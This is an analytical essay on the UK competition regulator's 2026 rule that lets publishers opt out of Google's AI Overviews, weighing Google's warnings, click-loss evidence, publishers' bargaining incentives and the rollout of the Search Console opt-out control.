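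The larger risk is to the quality of AI answers. Many publishers already have tools that block AI crawlers, so they could easily block Google's too. DMG Media expected some publishers that now allow Googlebot to block a crawler used only for AI. AI Overviews could therefore lose more material than under a grounding control that publishers have to find and switch on, and people who rely on the summaries would notice if enough good sources disappeared. But this loss would come from more publishers choosing to opt out, and the ordinary search results would remain. Crawler separation would cost more than a grounding control, perhaps much more for Google, but there is no good evidence that it would break Search.

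## What opt-outs could cost Google

Most of Google's Search revenue comes from clicks on the ads shown alongside ordinary results. In the third quarter of 2026, its "Search and other" business earned $63.35 billion, about half the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That was 12% more than a year earlier. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that people clicked on 8% more ads and advertisers paid 4% more per click, which together account for almost exactly 12%.

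An opt-out therefore reduces Google's ad revenue only if people search less, click on fewer ads, or become less valuable to advertisers. The local newspaper's story about the swimming pool probably has little effect on any of these. Few companies would pay to advertise beside search results about why a council is closing a pool, although some would pay to reach someone looking for swimming lessons.

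### Earning less from AI Mode

Google's Search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google gave lower earnings from AI Mode as one reason for the latest slowdown. Yet Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow* (Forrester, 2026) concluded that AI Mode was growing faster than its revenue.

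In the short term, Google might not lose money if opt-outs made AI Mode less useful. People who went back to the ordinary results might even see ads that earn Google more. But Google expects AI answers to make people search more. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* quotes Pichai as saying that people who use the AI features "use Search more". This does not prove that the features caused the extra searches, because people who already search a lot may be the most likely to try new features.

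The bigger commercial risk is that people leave Search. Somebody who gets a poor answer from Google can ask ChatGPT instead, and might later ask it which running shoes to buy, a search that advertisers would have paid Google to appear beside. Google's own assistant, Gemini, had reached one billion users by October 2026, so some people who left Search would still be using a Google product.

The newspaper can block OpenAI's crawler too, so ChatGPT would not necessarily give a better answer about the pool. If the newspaper refuses every AI company, they all lack the story. Google is at a disadvantage only if the newspaper refuses Google and lets a rival use the story. A rival with enough money might pay for such exclusive access.

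Google's February response to the CMA only partly supports the idea that people would quickly leave Search. Google called the AI market "hypercompetitive" and listed powerful rivals. But it objected when the CMA suggested that the rule would help AI assistants compete with Search. It noted that the CMA, in its designation decision, had called assistants "a limited alternative" to search engines and had expected people to use both for some time. If that is right, somewhat weaker AI Overviews would not drive many people away soon.

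### Engineers, rivals and free-riders

Google argued in the same response that separating its crawlers would take engineers away from new features to rebuild existing ones. It made a similar complaint about having to report to the CMA every six months. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that includes Google, told the CMA it had overlooked potential harm to future innovation in Search.

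Building an opt-out would take engineers away from other work, but so would complying with almost any regulation. Google made this argument mostly about crawler separation and reporting, rather than the grounding control. The CMA replied that Google had announced it was developing an opt-out anyway, which suggested that the work would not be very onerous. That is not conclusive, since a company may start expensive work because it expects a regulator to require it. The CMA also changed the reporting rules in ways it thought would reduce Google's costs. It did not respond separately to the trade group's point about innovation.

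Google's second commercial objection was that its AI rivals would not have to follow the same rules. It was mainly worried that competitors could copy its methods, because the draft would have made it explain how it used publishers' content and kept its answers accurate. Auer and Oliveira Neto, of the International Center for Law & Economics, warned more broadly of a two-tier system in which Google would need publishers' consent for grounding while other AI developers would have to follow only general copyright law.

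The CMA replied that the rule dealt with problems caused by Google's position in search, which other AI developers do not share. It made a concession on trade secrets in its notes on the final rule, letting Google leave out commercial information if publishing it might significantly harm the company's legitimate interests. This seems a sensible compromise. The gap between Google and its rivals is smaller in practice than in law, because publishers can already block OpenAI's crawler without losing their place in Google's results. The rule gives them a similar choice about Google's AI answers, though Google is legally required to respect it.

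The third objection was free-riding, which Google had raised against splitting Google-Extended into separate training and grounding controls. The problem is real. One recipe site loses almost nothing by refusing training, because the model can learn about cooking from other sites and may still send readers to the one that refused. If every recipe site refuses, the model gets worse and they may all get fewer visitors.

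However, the argument doesn't apply well to the grounding control. A newspaper that opts out of AI Overviews also gives up the links in them. It keeps its traffic from the ordinary results, but it still lets Google index its articles in return, as it did before AI Overviews existed. Some publishers made the opposite complaint to the CMA, saying that they had let Google crawl their work to display and link to it, and Google had then used it for AI.

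### What Google ruled out in April 2024

Google considered publisher controls two years before the CMA's final rule. *Search (incl SGE) Publisher Controls*, a set of Google slides dated 12 April 2024, became public as an exhibit in the US antitrust case. Google launched SGE, the Search Generative Experience, as AI Overviews the following month. Chetna Bindra, a product management executive, wrote the slides, according to *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options In AI Search*, a Bloomberg story syndicated by NDTV.

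Bindra listed six options. Some of their labels are missing from the scanned exhibit, but Press Gazette and Search Engine World's *Googles 5 Options and How it Decided to Force Websites into AI* transcribed them.

| Option | What would change for publishers | Label or recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | "Likely unstable" |
| 2 | No new control, but Google would explain that nosnippet limits more than display | Recommended as a minimum |
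| 3 | They could keep sections of a page out of indexing, training and display | For discussion |
| 4 | They could leave features that answer queries directly, but keep their snippets and ranking | For discussion |
| 5 | They could stop AI answers from displaying their content, but not stop training on it | For discussion |
| 6 | They could keep their content out of grounding | "Hard red line" |

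The transcriptions apply the label "red line" only to Option 6, which closely resembles the grounding control that Google called "achievable" in February 2026. A red line usually marks something a company doesn't want to do, rather than something it can't do. Bloomberg reported the phrase more broadly, as a refusal to let any publisher appear in Search without also supplying content to Google's AI features. But Google was still willing to discuss letting publishers opt out of being displayed in AI answers.

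Google's reason for setting that limit is less clear. Bloomberg reported that Google had concluded that giving publishers a choice would make training AI models for Search too complicated. The slides in the exhibit do not include that reasoning. Their page stamps suggest they came from a deck of at least 27 pages, so Google may have explained its decision on a page that is not public.

In the exhibit, Bindra recommended that Google "silently update" its guidance to publishers. Bindra advised against saying that the nosnippet tag kept content out of training, because Google did not want to explain the differences between its models. Bindra also advised against saying that the tag kept content out of grounding, "as this is evolving into a space for monetization". A note added that there might be some flexibility on this point.

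That last reason is plainly commercial, but it is a reason for keeping quiet about grounding, not necessarily for rejecting Option 6. Bindra might have meant that publishers were starting to charge AI companies for grounding, or that Google could charge its own customers for it. Either way, Google would have had a financial reason not to tell publishers that they could withhold something valuable.

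Reid, the head of Google Search, testified in May 2025 that if publishers could choose between AI features, each feature would need its own model. She said this would create "enormous complexity", because Google would have to buy more chips and would find it harder to answer quickly. Her argument makes sense for the US government's proposal, which covered training as well as individual products. But it does not explain why Google would reject a single opt-out from grounding, because Google can withhold a page from an answer without building another model.

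Google told Bloomberg that the document was an early list of options and did not reflect "feasibility or actual decisions". But Google then followed Bindra's recommendation and directed publishers to nosnippet instead of giving them a new control. Together with the remark about monetisation, this suggests that commercial interests influenced the decision, though it does not show how much.

### Removing European news from Search

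Google has tested removing publishers from Search altogether. From 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025, it removed results from 13,409 European news domains for 1% of its users in Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. Another 1% used Google as normal. Users stayed in the same group throughout, so Google could observe whether their habits gradually changed (Liu, 2025, *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content*).

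The removal covered Search, Google News and Discover (Google's feed of recommended articles). Before it began, Google compared two groups for four and a half months without changing anything, to check that they behaved alike. During the removal, the affected sites appeared 97% less often in Search. The table gives the results for the last four weeks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Product | Change in daily users | Change in ad revenue |
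|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.77% (−0.97 to −0.58) | +0.02% (−0.48 to +0.52) |
| Discover | −5.47% (−5.77 to −5.16) | −2.03% (−3.16 to −0.91) |
| Google News | +1.54% (−0.55 to +3.62) | No ads |

Slightly fewer people used Search, but Google's revenue from it did not measurably change. Liu attributed this to people searching less for news while still making the commercial searches that earn Google money. Google said that fewer than 2% of searches are for news and that it makes no money from the vast majority of them (Maher, 2025, *Google news revenue research 'self serving', 'pure propaganda' say industry experts*).

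The result for Search is compatible with a revenue loss of almost 0.5%, so it does not prove that news is worth nothing to Google. Applied to Google's worldwide Search revenue in the third quarter of 2026, that loss would be about $300 million a quarter. The result is equally compatible with a gain of about the same size.

Google also had an interest in a low figure, because it was negotiating payments to publishers under European copyright law. In August 2025 it added a note to *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (Liu, 2025) saying that an outside firm, Coalfire, had confirmed that the test setup and calculations were accurate. This confirmation is useful, but critics mostly objected to the test's design.

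Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer whose firm is helping lead a claim against Google for UK publishers, argued that users stayed because nobody told them what was missing or offered them an alternative. He thought the test confirmed Google's monopoly. David Buttle, a consultant who used to work for the Financial Times, said that counting daily users instead of searches probably understated the effect, because somebody who made nine searches instead of ten would still count as a daily user. Google replied that it cared about revenue, and that any lost searches would have earned it little or nothing.

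The test also left some news in the results because it did not remove publications from outside the European Economic Area. The Argentine news site Infobae was among the sites that gained the most clicks, along with YouTube and Wikipedia.

### From missing news to weaker AI answers

If British newspapers opt out of AI answers, they remove less than Google did in its test, because their links and previews stay in the ordinary results. The effect on Google's ad revenue should therefore be small, at least in the short term. The test's eleven weeks may have been too short for people to change their habits fully. Discover was still losing users when the test ended, and Liu projected that the loss would eventually reach about 7.3%.

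The test is much weaker evidence about the quality of AI answers, because an AI Overview may fill the gap left by a missing site with something misleading, while ordinary results just lack the link. Google measured how often people came back and how much revenue they brought in, but not whether they found the right answer. In his public summary, Liu accepted that Google was "less useful for news" without the European sites.

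Google's 2025 statement that news brought it no measurable ad revenue and its 2026 warning that opt-outs might harm Search are consistent, because answers can get worse without Google earning less. One of the CMA's reassurances was that it expected Google to pay important publishers to keep its answers good, but Google has less financial reason to do so if bad answers about news cost it almost nothing.

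Non-news sites could matter more to Google's revenue than news sites. A person asking which washing machine to buy is close to spending money, and few sites test washing machines properly. If those sites opted out, AI answers could get worse for the searches advertisers care about most. The European test cannot show how people would react, because reviews from outside the press stayed in the results.

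### How many sites would have to leave

Nobody seems to have published a test of how many sites must opt out before people notice. The table gives a rough estimate of how often a fact would disappear if publishers decided independently of each other and Google needed only one available page to get the fact right.

| Share of sites that opt out | Fact on 1 page | Fact on 3 pages | Fact on 10 pages |
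|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | Almost never |
| 30% | 30% | 2.7% | Almost never |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |

Even if half of all sites opted out, an AI Overview could almost always give the pool's closing date if ten pages had reported it, but it would miss the roof survey, which appeared on only one page, half the time.

Real publishers do not decide independently, because one company may own dozens of local newspapers and trade associations advise their members on the same questions. If all ten pages with the closing date belong to one group, one decision can remove them all. Large numbers of publishers might also opt out if they would lose little by doing so, as many already had with Gemini's training.

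### What payment would change

Google could fill many of the gaps by paying for content. It already has agreements to use longer news previews from more than 4,400 publications in 24 EU countries, according to Liu, and it offers these agreements to eligible publishers of all sizes. Google can therefore make deals with many publishers without negotiating with each one separately.

Google can also afford to pay publishers. Liu used a gross margin of 77.3% for Search, so Google keeps about 77 cents of each dollar after direct costs. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, each 1% of Search revenue paid to publishers would cost Google about $2.5 billion a year. To the extent that Google can buy the missing content at a reasonable price, people who search would keep their answers, and the danger to Search would depend on how much profit Google is willing to give up.

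How much Google would offer a publisher depends on how much it would lose without that publisher. For most sites, this is close to nothing, because Google can use another page. A thousand sites that threatened to leave together could ask for far more than the same sites negotiating separately. The CMA expected opt-outs to improve publishers' bargaining position and give Google more reason to make sure publishers benefited from its use of their work.

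Google itself made a similar argument when it objected to rules on crediting sources. It said that if it sent publishers too little traffic, more of them might opt out, which would affect its ability to show AI Overviews and AI Mode. It concluded that it already had every reason to credit publishers well. Google was evidently willing to treat the loss of publishers' content as a serious commercial threat when that helped its case against another rule.

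A threat to opt out is probably more effective from a site that tests washing machines than from the local newspaper. The roof survey may matter a lot to people in the town, but it attracts few advertisers, so Google has little commercial reason to pay for it. In June 2026 the CMA did not require Google to pay publishers, but said it would bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value" if publishers needed it.

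## Whether publishers can afford to opt out

Many critics expected an opt-out to change Search too little, despite Google's warning that it could break Search. An AI Overview appears above the ordinary links whether or not a local newspaper contributes to it. A newspaper that opts out loses its link in the summary, and readers who are satisfied with the summary still don't scroll down to its headline.

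Cohen and Davies (2026) make this argument most fully in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*. Cohen is at the University of Oxford, and Davies is a doctoral researcher at University College London who used to work at Google. They argued that the CMA was solving the wrong problem, because the harm comes from readers getting their answer from the Overview and never clicking, no matter whose articles Google used to write it.

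Cohen and Davies also doubted that the opt-out was a real choice. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that extra options add to people's freedom only if some of them are worth choosing, and Cohen and Davies thought this one was not. A publisher that opted out would fall behind competitors that stayed in, which made opting out "commercial self-sabotage". Opting out would also require active steps, which small publishers might find hardest.

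Whether opting out hurts a publisher depends on how many clicks its site loses to AI Overviews and how many it gains from their links.

### How many clicks AI Overviews take

The best public evidence comes from an experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen. In early 2026 they recruited more than 1,000 people to install a Chrome extension, which removed AI Overviews from Google's results for a randomly chosen group and left the page unchanged for the rest. Agarwal and Sen observed them for two weeks and reported the results in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition. When an Overview appeared, people clicked on 39.8% fewer ordinary links to other sites, and searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%. Clicks on ads did not change, so the loss fell on websites rather than on Google.

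The participants were in the United States, according to ISB's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, and people who agree to install a research extension may use the web more than most. But Meng Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, cites a second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, that also found a fall of about 40%. (Meng Liu, of Washington University in St. Louis, is not the Liu who reported Google's European news test.)

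The 40% loss of clicks applies only to searches that produce an AI Overview. By mid-2026 these made up about 40% of Google searches in the United States, according to figures that Meng Liu quotes. A site with a typical mix of searches would therefore lose about 16% of its clicks from Google, if searches with an Overview would otherwise bring as many clicks on average as searches without one. A site that answers simple factual questions would probably lose more.

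Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, found a smaller effect on Wikipedia. Google introduced AI Overviews for all American users in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until at least 2025. The researchers compared search traffic to about half a million English articles with traffic to the same articles in German, and did the same for French. From May to December 2024, English articles lost 5.45% of their search visits relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French ones. The researchers estimated the total loss at about 100 million visits a month.

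Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimate averages over many readers who never saw an AI Overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed Overviews for only some queries. If American readers accounted for the whole fall, their search visits would have dropped by 12% to 14%. The comparison could mislead if something else changed only for English readers, such as a faster move to AI assistants. A higher estimate for English Wikipedia, about 15% overall, still appears in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), but the October 2026 version of Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's paper gives roughly a third of that.

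*Measuring Google AI Overviews* also cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade association for publishers. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, the median publisher's traffic from Google Search was 10% lower than a year earlier, and twice as many publishers reported a fall as reported a rise. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiments because it had no comparison group, so changes in ranking or a quieter period for news might explain part of the fall.

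AI Overviews do not hurt every site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found Reddit communities received more comments, from more people, after exposure to AI Overviews. They suggest that Reddit may benefit because Google's summaries link to it often, even though it does not usually rank near the top of the ordinary results.

Most sites get very little traffic from links in AI Overviews. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing data from a representative panel of 900 American adults, who clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. This supports Tim Cowen's description of this traffic as "meagre crumbs".

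### Google's reply to the traffic evidence

Google denies that AI Overviews harm publishers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan summarise its position as being that the summaries make searching easier and more satisfying and link people to helpful pages, so both searches and visits to publishers may increase. Agarwal and Sen found no change in how often people searched over two weeks, though that may be too short for new habits to form. A 2% rise in searches, the top of the range Reid gave in court, would offset only a small part of a 16% loss.

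Google also objected to the CMA's data on how much traffic it sends to news and press publishers, apparently including the figure of 37% of online referrals. It criticised the CMA's method and said the regulator had therefore overestimated the rule's benefits. The details are in a confidential annex. The CMA based the 37% on 13 responses to its requests for information, a small sample even of the press.

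The CMA replied that the benefits it had left out of its calculation were larger than any overestimate of the kind Google suggested, but it did not collect more data. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a rule is worth its cost, but it leaves the 37% figure in doubt. The dispute matters less for the effect of AI Overviews, because the experiments measured clicks directly and did not use the CMA's figure.

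### Two newspapers and one AI Overview

Suppose that only the local newspaper and a regional rival have covered the swimming pool's closure, and that people search for the story 1,000 times. Without an AI Overview, they click on the newspapers' ordinary links 500 times (an invented figure), split evenly between the two. An Overview cuts those clicks by 40%, as in the experiments, to 300. The links in the Overview add 10 clicks, or 1% of searches, which go to whichever newspapers still appear in it. If both opt out, Google has no coverage to summarize and shows no Overview.

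The table gives the clicks for each newspaper, with the local one first.

| | Regional newspaper stays | Regional newspaper leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper stays | 155 and 155 | 160 and 150 |
| Local newspaper leaves | 150 and 160 | 250 and 250 |

If the regional newspaper stays, the local one gets 155 clicks by staying and 150 by leaving, so it stays. The regional newspaper faces the same choice, so both stay and get 155 clicks each, although each would get 250 if both left.

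This is a collective-action problem. The local newspaper would leave if it knew that its rival was leaving, since staying alone would bring it only 160 clicks, but it stays because it doubts that its rival will go. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each newspaper would stay even if it knew that the other was leaving. With only two newspapers, the local one needs only a little confidence that its rival will leave. It would lose 5 clicks by leaving if its rival stayed and gain 90 if its rival left too, so leaving is worth the risk if the chance of its rival leaving is more than about 5%.

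Real publishers are much less likely to gain by opting out, because Google can usually write an Overview from many other pages. If it can use the council's press release, both newspapers may opt out and still have an Overview above their links. They would then get 150 clicks each, slightly fewer than if they had stayed in.

On these figures, a newspaper that opts out achieves almost nothing but also loses almost nothing, so "self-sabotage" is too strong a term unless it loses more than the clicks on its link in the summary. Cohen and Davies thought it would. They cited data from a marketing agency, Seer Interactive, in which people clicked on the ordinary results of sites cited in an Overview almost three times as often as on those of other sites. If the citation caused the whole difference, a newspaper that was the only one to opt out would get about 75 of the 300 ordinary clicks, half as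 many as if it had stayed.

The citation probably causes much less of the difference than that. Google tends to cite sites that already rank well, and people click on those more anyway. Meng Liu found that, among sites that block Google-Extended, Google's AI Overviews cited about 43% of those in the top ten results for the same search, but only 12% of those ranked 11 to 20. An experiment that randomly removed a site's citation and left the rest of the page unchanged would give a better estimate.

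Cohen and Davies also warned that AI Overviews would become less reliable if authoritative sites left. They added a political risk, because publishers whose backers want influence rather than profit have every reason to stay, while those that depend on advertising or subscriptions might leave. These warnings are in some tension with their prediction that opting out would change little. The warnings and the prediction could both come true if only a few important sites left, which is also when Google's own warning is most plausible.

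### What could change the result

The newspapers could agree to leave together. In the two-newspaper example, the agreement would need no penalties, because a newspaper that stayed alone would get fewer clicks than if both left. But if a citation is as valuable as Seer Interactive's data suggest, the newspaper that stayed would get about 235 clicks, almost as many as the 250 from a joint exit. If citations were worth slightly more, it would gain by breaking the agreement. Competing publishers might also need legal permission, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to withhold what they supply.

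German publishers once refused to let Google show their snippets, and they lost visits when Google stopped showing them, according to research that Meng Liu cites. A publisher that opts out of AI Overviews today is in a better position than they were because it keeps its ordinary snippet.

Opting publishers out by default, as DMG Media wanted, could help as much as an agreement. The two newspapers would then start with 250 clicks each, and neither would gain by being the only one of the two to join AI Overviews. Cohen and Davies did not endorse an opt-in, but thought it better than the CMA's proposal. The council could still opt in, as it could under an agreement, and supply enough information for an Overview.

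If Google paid each newspaper the value of 95 clicks for every 1,000 searches, both would be as well off as if there were no Overview. But Google could keep its Overview for less by paying only one of them. If the other newspaper left, a payment worth a little more than 90 clicks would make staying the better choice. The newspaper without a deal would be left with 150 clicks. By September 2026 Google was paying about a hundred invited publishers when their content contributed to an AI answer, according to trade press reports that Meng Liu cites.

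A publisher acting alone has the most power when its content is exclusive. The local newspaper can keep its roof survey out of the Overview, at least until another site rewrites the story.

Cohen and Davies argued that such copying would give a newspaper less reason to pay for its next investigation, because rivals that repeated its findings would get the traffic and the credit. The CMA's rules on crediting sources wouldn't help, because Google would be correctly citing the pages it had used.

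### What the critics wanted instead

Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology and justice, was more hopeful about the opt-out than Cohen and Davies. In its response to the CMA, it said an opt-out would give publishers "a fighting chance of survival" and a more equal footing in negotiations. It mainly demanded that Google not penalise publishers in its rankings for opting out, and that the CMA act faster, with temporary measures until the full rule took effect. Foxglove had been asking for an opt-out since June 2025.

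Foxglove also wanted outside auditors to check Google's compliance, citing earlier cases. One was a screen that Google added to Android phones in Europe to let people choose a search engine. Foxglove said this had shifted market share by less than one percentage point, which suggests that people may not use a choice even when a regulator secures it.

The final rule met the demand about penalties more fully than the draft had. The CMA added a provision that bars Google from retaliating outside the UK, for example by demoting a publisher's pages in other countries because the publisher had opted out in Britain. Google got six months to comply with most of the rule, which several publishers' groups considered too long. The CMA did not initially require an independent audit.

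Tobitt reported that Movement for an Open Web asked for "enforced unbundling" and payment for the business that publishers had lost. Unbundling would at least address one problem with individual opt-outs, which leave the Overview at the top of the page. Cohen and Davies went further, suggesting that regulators could order Google to withdraw AI Overviews altogether, but they acknowledged that a regulator would have to prove that no milder remedy would work. Withdrawing them would also take the summaries away from everyone who finds them useful.

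The News Media Association wanted the law to require Google to negotiate payment. Its chief executive, Owen Meredith, told Tobitt that publishers would otherwise still face "significant barriers" to a fair price. This requirement would help the local newspaper more than the right to opt out alone, since Google might never approach it without one. But somebody would still have to set the price if the two sides disagreed. Meredith was disappointed that a formal rule on fair payment was at least 12 months away, according to Digiday's *Google's forced AI opt out*.

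Courtney Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty at the Open Markets Institute, welcomed the final rule as a first step. Radsch (2026), in *UK Regulator Staunches Google's AI Content Grab*, used the term "compelled consent", which she attributed to the CMA, for the old arrangement in which publishers had to supply content to Google's AI to appear in its search results. She wanted news organisations to have real leverage over the terms and said the rule's success would depend on enforcement. The opt-out removes that requirement, but a newspaper that doesn't opt out because its rivals haven't is still under pressure, now from competition between publishers as well as from Google.

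Magali Eben, a competition lawyer at the University of Glasgow, questioned whether competition law could settle the matter. CREATe's *New working paper* (2026), which introduces her research, describes the publishers' difficulty as a structural problem in how online content is funded. Eben also asked whether competition authorities were working "in the shadow of copyright". They can change how publishers and Google bargain, but the price depends partly on what copyright law lets Google do without permission. The CMA said its rule was independent of copyright policy, which the British government was still developing.

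### The CMA's case for bargaining power

Some respondents told the CMA that AI Overviews were so prominent that publishers would feel unable to opt out. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? were among those asking the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA acknowledged these concerns but still expected the opt-out control to reduce the imbalance of power between publishers and Google. It said it would monitor whether publishers could get fair payment and would bring forward further measures if needed.

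Meng Liu gives a good reason why the control might improve a publisher's position even if the publisher never uses it. Google has a reason to pay for content only if its owner can plausibly threaten to withhold it. The opt-out lets a publisher make that threat while putting much less at risk than before. If links in AI Overviews bring in little traffic, the threat is more believable, because the publisher would lose little by carrying it out. But the threat may not matter to Google if another site has the same information.

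The CMA tried to keep competition between publishers even by extending the right to opt out to every publisher whose content appears in AI answers to British users, including those based abroad. Otherwise, a British site that opted out might lose readers to foreign rivals that had no such right. But a local newspaper that opts out could still lose readers to a rival that chooses not to.

The CMA plans to judge whether the rule is working by tracking how many publishers use the controls and what deals they make with Google. The deals may be better evidence of publishers' bargaining power than the number of opt-outs, since a publisher that gets a fair price for staying in has no need to opt out.

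## What happened when Google had to build the opt-out

Google began acting on websites' opt-outs from its AI answers on 17 June 2026, twenty weeks after Eden warned against breaking Search. In January the company had said it was "exploring" new controls, and on 18 March, in another public statement about the consultation, it said it was developing them. The CMA took this as a sign that the work was unlikely to be very burdensome.

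The CMA imposed its publisher conduct requirement on 3 June, and Google started testing its opt-out control the same day. The table compares the rule's timetable with Google's launch.

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2026 | The CMA imposes the rule, and Google begins its test |
| 17 June 2026 | Google starts acting on opt-outs, at first for UK sites |
| 31 August 2026 | Google finishes making the control available to all websites worldwide |
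| 1 December 2026 | Google adds click figures for its AI features |
| 3 December 2026 | Most of the rule comes into force |
| 3 March 2027 | Page-level controls are due |

Google therefore had the main control working more than five months before the rule required it. This shows that Google could build one, but outsiders can't tell how hard it was because they don't know how many engineers worked on it or how much of the groundwork Google had already done.

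### What the rule requires

The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) sets out five duties, similar to those in the January draft. Google must give publishers effective controls, which now cover fine-tuning as well as grounding. It must explain how it uses publishers' content and supply figures on how people engage with that content in AI search features. It must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and explain its approach.

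Google's objections did change some details. The January draft would have made Google give users a route to any page that had made a "significant contribution" to an AI answer. Google replied that identifying those pages is inherently difficult, and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources, which would make Search worse. The CMA accepted that the term was ambiguous and technically hard to apply, and removed it. It also dropped a requirement that Google publish figures on the factual accuracy of its AI answers, partly because Google's rivals would not have had to publish theirs. In both cases Google had explained how a specific requirement would cause harm, which it had not done when it warned about the grounding control.

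The CMA was less receptive to Google's claim that publishers could already judge the quality of the visits it sent them. It wanted Google to label each visit so that a publisher's own software could tell whether the reader came from an AI feature or from the ordinary results. The local newspaper might learn from a simple count that 100 people had arrived from AI Overviews. With labels, it could also find out how many of them read a second article or bought a subscription, without relying on Google's opinion of what a good visit was.

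### A switch in Search Console

The control is a setting in Search Console, and every site is included by default. If the owner opts out, Google stops linking to the site in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, and stops using its pages to ground those features' answers. Google warned in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that sites that opt out would get no traffic from these features.

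Search Console divides a site into "properties". A property can be a whole domain, a subdomain such as a blog, or all the pages whose addresses begin the same way. Each one follows the setting of the property above it unless the owner changes it. Google's help page has examples of separate settings for folders within a site, although PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* described the control as working only for an entire domain. The local newspaper could therefore put its investigations in their own folder and exclude that, while leaving its football reports available. If the roof story is in the same folder as the rest of the news, the newspaper will probably have to wait for the page-level control that Google resisted to exclude that story alone.

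Google says on the help page that a change generally takes a few days, and that some content may take longer to disappear because of temporary cached copies. That fits Guardian Media Group's account of AI systems that work from saved copies of an index. A two-day delay hardly matters to a recipe site, but most of the interest in a news story could be gone by then.

Google also promises that the setting "isn't used as a ranking or inclusion signal" in other parts of Search, so the newspaper should keep its position in the ordinary results. But Google can move parts of ordinary Search into its AI features. *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* (Southern, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google was putting Top Stories, a row of recent news articles, inside AI Overviews, and that a site that opted out might lose its place there. This would not obviously break the promise or the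 rule, since both protect a site's treatment outside the AI features. But the more of the results page Google moves into AI answers, the more a publisher loses by opting out.

Google first launched the setting for sites on .co.uk addresses. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026) reported that by 9 July some site owners in the United States and elsewhere could also see it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) confirmed the worldwide launch at the end of August.

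Google did not have to launch the control worldwide, because the rule covers only AI answers shown to people in the UK. If Google had expected the control to damage Search, it would have had a good reason to limit it to the UK. Still, it may have launched worldwide because one system for everyone could be cheaper to run, as the CMA had pointed out, or because regulators elsewhere were looking at the same problem.

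### Why publishers waited

There seems to be no public count of sites that have opted out, but publishers' comments in the autumn suggest that few large ones had. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, which owns the product-testing site Trusted Reviews. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*, also reported that The Economist had not yet tested the control. An executive at the Daily Mail said it still mattered to be where users were.

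The main reason was a lack of information. Google had added a report on its AI features to Search Console in June, but it showed only impressions, the number of times a site's pages appeared. A newspaper could learn that AI Overviews had linked to it 10,000 times without knowing whether those links brought 20 readers or 500. Phil Andraos, the general manager of Reuters Digital, told Digiday that with enough data his company could decide "very quickly".

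Google had until 3 December to provide click figures. On 2 November it still had nothing to announce, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*. Google released the figures on 1 December, along with click-through rates (the share of impressions that lead to a click). It also planned to show publishers groups of related queries and their share of AI impressions, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*.

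Dicker had expected the click figures shortly before Black Friday, when publishers that earn money from shopping recommendations would be reluctant to experiment. They came four days after Black Friday, in the middle of the Christmas shopping season, so some of these publishers may well wait until January. By early December publishers had had the figures for less than a week, so low take-up by then is poor evidence that they don't want to opt out.

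Some also disliked having a single switch for everything. Eilidh Wilson, head of policy at the Professional Publishers Association, complained that a publisher had to opt out of all the AI features or none of them. The CMA had considered separate switches and decided not to require them, so offering only one is not a failure to comply.

Publishers also had money to consider. At a Press Gazette conference on 30 June, they heard that it would be a "travesty" if none of them used the opt-out. But Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, noted that Google had reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they left AI Overviews. It makes sense that Google won't pay for content it can't use, but the condition makes opting out more expensive for the publishers Google most wants to keep, and their departure would be the best test of its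 warning.

Google has meanwhile given publishers more reason to stay in by making links more prominent in AI Overviews and AI Mode and adding rows of timely articles. David Buttle, the consultant who had criticised Google's European news test, thinks the company wants to send publishers just enough traffic that they stay in voluntarily and don't insist on payment. He may be right, but the CMA had hoped the threat of opt-outs would push Google to make its AI features more useful to publishers, and these changes could be an early sign of that.

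### The first click figures

When Google released the click data, it said that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI search features had a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. This means the other half had the same rate or a lower one, so the claim is less encouraging for publishers than it sounds.

In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) checked the websites he had access to and found that most did not have a higher click-through rate in AI features. AI impressions in Search rose on every site between the two periods he compared, but the click-through rate fell on most of them. He acknowledged that his sites were not a fair sample of the web, so this does not refute Google.

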